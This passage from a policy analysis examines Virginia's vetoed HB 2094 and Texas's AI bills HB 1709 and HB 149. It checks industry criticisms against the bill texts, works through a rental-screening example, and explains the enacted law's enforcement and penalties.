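Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, the last day he could act on it. He did not cite either figure. In *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025), he argued that the bill would cost the state jobs and investment, that its "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-moving industry, and that it would most burden small firms without large legal departments. He added that existing laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy and libel.

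The bill's text best supports his point about small firms, because it has no exemption for them. But an amendment could have added one, as Colorado's act had shown.

The argument from existing law is weaker. The bill covered only unlawful discrimination, so it forbade few outcomes that other laws allowed. But it added notice, and people struggle to use the existing laws without notice, as consumer groups had argued in Connecticut.

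Youngkin also pointed to his Executive Order 30, which set standards for AI in state government. Ogletree Deakins noted that these standards apply to private companies when they supply AI to state agencies. The order therefore mostly covered the public bodies that HB 2094 had left out, and it did nothing for someone turned down by a private employer or landlord.

Maldonado said she was disappointed and called HB 2094 "our bill on algorithmic fairness", according to *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another*. An override needed two-thirds of the vote in each chamber, and the bill had never won much more than half in either. The House sustained the veto on 2 April.

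### Virginia's later AI bills

In February 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents communications and technology firms, asked a Virginia House committee to reject another AI bill, HB 713. CCIA (2026) warned of "an expansive and fragmented regulatory regime" that would discourage innovation. Business groups had made a similar argument against HB 2094. SIIA's letter that month was about HB 635, a chatbot bill.

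## Texas's bill, from HB 1709 to HB 149

Capriglione filed HB 1709 on 23 December 2024. It resembled Colorado's act much more closely than the law Texas eventually passed did. The tech industry called it too broad and burdensome, and it never reached a House committee, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry*. In March 2025 he filed a narrower replacement, HB 149, under the same name. SIIA's testimony dates from January, so it concerns only HB 1709.

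### What HB 1709 would have required

Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* put duties on businesses whose AI systems were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Its list of such decisions was longer than Colorado's and included transportation, home utilities and elections. It exempted small businesses, as the federal Small Business Administration defines them.

As in Colorado, developers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and give deployers a written report on each high-risk system. They also had to keep detailed records of the data used to develop any generative AI. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* that the EU's AI Act requires only summaries of this data. Distributors also had to take reasonable care, and had to withdraw any system they had reason to think broke the rules.

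Deployers had to stop using a system in the same circumstances. Like Colorado's deployers, they had to repeat their impact assessments every year and after any substantial modification. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, wrote on his blog that companies using the most advanced language models would be rewriting their assessments constantly, because developers modify such models almost monthly. That seems exaggerated, since the bill counted a modification as substantial only if it was deliberate and reasonably increased the risk of discrimination.

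The bill also banned some uses of AI outright:

- manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- giving people social scores;
- identifying individuals from biometric data and images gathered online;
- inferring traits such as religion or sex from biometric data;
- exploiting traits such as age or disability to influence people harmfully;
- producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

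The last ban applied to any system "capable of producing" such material. This wording could have outlawed a general-purpose image generator even if its developer had tried to block this use. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who largely supported the bill, told Meyer that the provision raised free-speech concerns.

The attorney general would have enforced the law after giving a company 30 days to fix a violation. Fines would have ranged from $50,000 to $100,000 for most violations left unfixed, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for banned uses or violations that a company could not fix. Continuing violations could have added up to $40,000 a day. Virginia's penalties were far lower. Abbate did not mention the fines in her testimony.

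A ten-member AI Council, attached to the governor's office, would have advised state agencies and looked for laws that held back innovation. It could also have adopted rules, including standards for "ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment".

### What SIIA liked

Abbate said the bill largely aligned with Colorado's law, the NIST framework and the EU's rules. She welcomed the effort to fit it to Texas's existing privacy law. She was also "very supportive" of its workforce grants, which would have paid for AI training at Texas companies, schools and community colleges. The grants could have covered equipment and technology, so SIIA members that sell to schools might have gained some business.

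HB 1709 aligned with NIST by requiring developers to report performance on NIST's metrics. But the bill used NIST's profile for generative AI, an odd choice for software that only assigns a score. It was less closely aligned with Colorado than Abbate suggested, because its test for a "substantial factor" was much harder to meet than Colorado's. Under HB 1709, an output met the test only if the decision-maker considered it, it was likely to alter the outcome, and it "weighed more heavily than any other factor".

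She also praised the bill's "clear disclosure" requirement. HB 1709 put that duty on developers as well as deployers, although she had just asked the working group to put it on deployers alone.

### The criticisms checked against the text

Abbate called "high-risk AI", "substantial factor" and "algorithmic discrimination" ambiguous. The complaint is weakest for "algorithmic discrimination", because the bill covered only discrimination that state or federal law already prohibited. It is stronger for "substantial factor", because a developer would have had to know whether its software outweighed every other consideration in a decision that a customer had not yet made. Scherer worried instead that rubber-stamping would let companies avoid the law, and he preferred an earlier draft that covered any "contributing factor".

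Abbate missed another problem with the definitions. The bill listed employment among the consequential decisions, but its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". It is therefore unclear whether the bill would have protected job applicants at all.

Her objection to an exemption for "human oversight" is harder to match to the text, because HB 1709 as filed did not use those words. She probably meant an exemption much like New Mexico's, for pattern-detecting software subject to "sufficient human review". Her objection had merit, since the bill never said how much review was sufficient. But this exemption would have helped few companies. Many more could have avoided the bill's rules through the requirement that software outweigh every other factor.

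Her argument about distributors was stronger. The bill defined "deploy" as "to put into effect or commercialize", so a reseller was arguably also a deployer and would have to write a yearly impact assessment of a product that other people used. If it put its own name on the product, it became a developer too. The bill also required the attorney general to notify distributors of violations, but its provisions on fixing violations and paying fines named only developers and deployers.

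The open-source exemption was inconsistent, as she said. A system counted as open source only if it was free for anyone to use for any purpose, but its developer qualified for the exemption only by taking reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use it as a high-risk system without substantial modifications. A developer who publishes a general-purpose language model can hardly do both. SIIA wanted legislators to make the language consistent and protect open-source developers. But under a complete exemption, a company using a free model to choose tenants would have had no developer's report to rely on.

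Abbate's last criticism was that the AI Council's role might overlap with the attorney general's. The overlap in enforcement was small, since the Council could not fine anyone. The more serious uncertainty was whether the Council's ethical standards would bind companies. The bill allowed only rules necessary for the Council's duties, but one of those duties was to ensure that AI systems were ethical, which could justify almost any rule. Abbate proposed joint oversight committees and a process for resolving disputes, but neither would have settled whether the standards were binding.

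SIIA made these points to the multistate working group and does not appear to have written to Texas legislators about either bill. HB 1709 had no committee hearing, and HB 149 had one in each chamber. SIIA's name is not in the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for the House hearing on 26 March, its *Witness List* (2025) for the Senate hearing on 1 May, or the Texas House of Representatives' *Compilation of Public Comments* (2025). The Business Software Alliance did comment, asking the House committee to consider how the banned uses would affect companies that make business software.

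### Why Capriglione started again

Much of the pressure came from the political right. Before HB 1709 was filed, two dozen people, most of them from free-market groups, signed a letter against the draft, which the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*. They called the draft a "restrictive, blue-state model", said it protected open-source projects too little, and recommended Utah's lighter rules. They also warned that it would hurt small businesses and favour "Big Tech", a concern the filed bill partly addressed by exempting small businesses. SIIA did not sign the letter.

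Capriglione had hoped to write a "red state model" for other Republican legislators, according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025). In February 2025 he was still defending HB 1709 and told Pluribus News that Texans had valid reasons to demand accountability. A month later he had replaced it with a new bill. Spencer Ward, director of the legislature's technology caucus, said in Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* that the new bill better reflected what "various groups" had told them. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025) reported that fellow Republicans had found the Colorado-style language too restrictive.

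After HB 149 became law, Capriglione told IAPP that Colorado regulated high-risk uses while Texas aimed to prevent harm from misuse. He said he had wanted to avoid an excessive burden and had listened to industry. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested that legislators may also have narrowed the bill to placate Congress, which was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The dates don't fit that explanation well, at least for the main rewrite, because Capriglione said he had filed the bill before Congress floated the ban.

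### What HB 149 dropped and kept

Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149*, filed on 14 March 2025, dropped HB 1709's high-risk category, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. It also dropped the small-business exemption, although small businesses now had far less to comply with. Bans on social scoring and biometric identification now applied only to government. The remaining bans on private companies depended mostly on intent. The bill prohibited developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", and added that disparate impact alone did not prove intent.

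HB 149 kept HB 1709's sandbox and, at first, a consumer's right to appeal harmful AI decisions and have them explained. A new section banned "political viewpoint discrimination" and would have stopped online platforms from using AI to restrict users over their political speech.

That section drew most of the remaining opposition. James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, was the only witness listed against the bill at the House hearing. Czerniawski (2025) praised Capriglione for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions", but argued that the viewpoint section violated the platforms' own free-speech rights. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, raised the same objection in its testimony. It also feared that the unclear meaning of "intent" would make developers liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted, and opposed a growing patchwork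 of state laws.

Legislators addressed much of this. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* shows that the House committee kept the viewpoint section but protected companies from liability when someone else misuses their system. The enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), has that protection but no viewpoint section. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with the "sole intent" of infringing someone's rights under the US Constitution. Consumers lost the right to appeal and the right to an explanation.

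The final AI Council has seven members and sits within the state's Department of Information Resources. It can study AI, train government staff, report to legislators and recommend changes to the sandbox, but it cannot adopt binding rules. Sandbox tests can last up to 36 months. The programme does not waive the law's own bans, which is why Ferraro and Saber (2025) called it "a shallow safe harbor" in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*.

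### A rental-screening tool under both bills

Suppose a large landlord in Dallas buys a program that scores rental applicants from 1 to 100 using their income, credit history and past evictions. The landlord rejects everyone who scores below 60. Black applicants score below 60 more often, partly because they are more likely to have eviction records, but nobody intended the disparity.

Under HB 1709, the program would have been high-risk because it affected access to housing and its score outweighed everything else. The developer would have had to describe the program's limits and discrimination risks. The landlord would have had to examine those risks every year and notify the authorities and the affected applicants if the program had caused unlawful discrimination. But if a leasing agent had treated the score as one factor among several, these duties might not have applied.

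The bill would have given applicants limited protection. It required notice only for systems "intended to interact with consumers", which may not include a program that calculates scores in a back office. A rejected applicant could appeal only if the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, though she might have argued that being refused a flat did so.

HB 1709 also banned anyone from using AI to classify people by their behaviour or personal characteristics in order to produce a social score "or similar categorical estimation". A tenant-screening score based on past evictions comes close to that wording, though Capriglione probably did not mean to outlaw such screening.

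HB 149 does not require this landlord to provide any of the reports, assessments or notices. The gap between Black and other applicants would not by itself prove a violation. If an email showed that the landlord had asked the developer to count evictions more heavily to keep Black tenants out, the attorney general would have a case. Otherwise a rejected applicant would have to rely on existing housing law, and nobody would have to tell her that software had scored her. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) noted that the new bill did not require anyone to check whether AI had discriminatory effects.

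A city housing authority would face somewhat stricter rules. It would have to tell applicants when they were interacting with AI, and it could not use a social score that led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.

### SIIA's criticisms and the enacted law

Most of SIIA's criticisms no longer applied once the high-risk framework was gone. But legislators could have kept the distributor role or the Council's powers without that framework, and HB 149 as filed did still define a distributor.

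| SIIA's criticism of HB 1709 | Enacted HB 149 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "High-risk AI" is ambiguous | No such category | Vanished with the framework |
| "Substantial factor" is ambiguous | Term not used | Vanished with the framework |
| "Algorithmic discrimination" is ambiguous | Bans intentional unlawful discrimination against a defined protected class | Vanished, with a narrower ban in its place |
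| "Human oversight" exemption may create loopholes | No such exemption | Vanished with the framework |
| Distributor's responsibilities are unclear | No defined distributor, though the ban on sexual content covers anyone who distributes such a system | Mostly fixed |
| Open-source exemption is inconsistent | No exemption, so the bans apply to open-source developers too | Vanished, without the protection SIIA wanted |
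| Council's role may conflict with the attorney general's | Council cannot make binding rules; the attorney general has almost exclusive enforcement power | Fixed |

SIIA also lost provisions it had praised. The new law omits the workforce grants and most of the proposed changes to the state's privacy law, including a right to know whether an AI system would use one's personal data. The law's disclosure rules came closer to what SIIA wanted. They require government agencies and health care providers, but not developers, to tell people when they are dealing with AI. A public school that offers pupils a tutoring chatbot would probably have to label it as AI.

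### Passage and the governor's message

The House passed HB 149 by 146 votes to 3 on 23 April 2025, and the Senate passed an amended version by 31 to 0 on 23 May. The House accepted the Senate's changes a week later by 121 to 17. One change, which TCJL traced to the Senate committee, treats federally insured banks as compliant with the discrimination ban if they follow banking law.

Some free-market groups still urged Governor Greg Abbott to veto the bill. Bloomberg Law reported that they included the R Street Institute, whose Adam Thierer had called the March version "a sensible course correction".

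Abbott signed HB 149 on 22 June with a message about the proposed federal ban, under which states could lose federal funds. He wrote that he was signing because the final form of federal law was unclear, and that state agencies were to protect the funding if Congress prohibited enforcement. Congress had dropped the ban from its budget bill by the time Ferraro and Saber wrote in mid-July.

### How enforcement works from 2026

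HB 149 took effect on 1 January 2026. Only the attorney general can bring a case, but other state agencies can penalise businesses they license if a court has found a violation and the attorney general recommends a penalty. A company has 60 days to fix a violation. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have fixed but did not, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not fix.

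HB 149 makes investigations easier to start than HB 1709 would have. HB 1709 would have required the attorney general to have reasonable cause to suspect a violation, while HB 149 requires only a single consumer complaint. The attorney general can then demand descriptions of the system's purpose, data, performance and limits, along with other documents reasonably necessary to investigate. SIIA had wanted Connecticut to restrict open-ended demands of this kind. Ferraro and Saber expected the law to expose many companies to review but few to punishment.

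The attorney general cannot use the law's new investigative power until someone complains through an online form, which the office had until 1 September 2026 to publish. The law also excuses state agencies from new duties that legislators have not funded. The Texas Tribune put the bill's cost at $25 million, with 20 new staff, 12 of them in the attorney general's office.

It is uncertain how large the penalties could become. Capriglione told IAPP that an insurer whose software wrongly refused 5,000 homeowners could be liable for each refusal. At $80,000 each, the total would be $400 million. His example is poor because the discrimination ban exempts insurers that are subject to insurance discrimination law. A landlord would be a better example, but the law prohibits developing or deploying a system with unlawful intent, so a court might count one deployment as one violation however many people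 it affected.

The defences are generous. A company is not liable if it discovers a violation through testing or through feedback from others. The March version also required the company to fix the violation, but the final text of this defence does not. A landlord who tested a deliberately discriminatory program and kept using it could try to rely on the omission, though a court would probably resist that reading.
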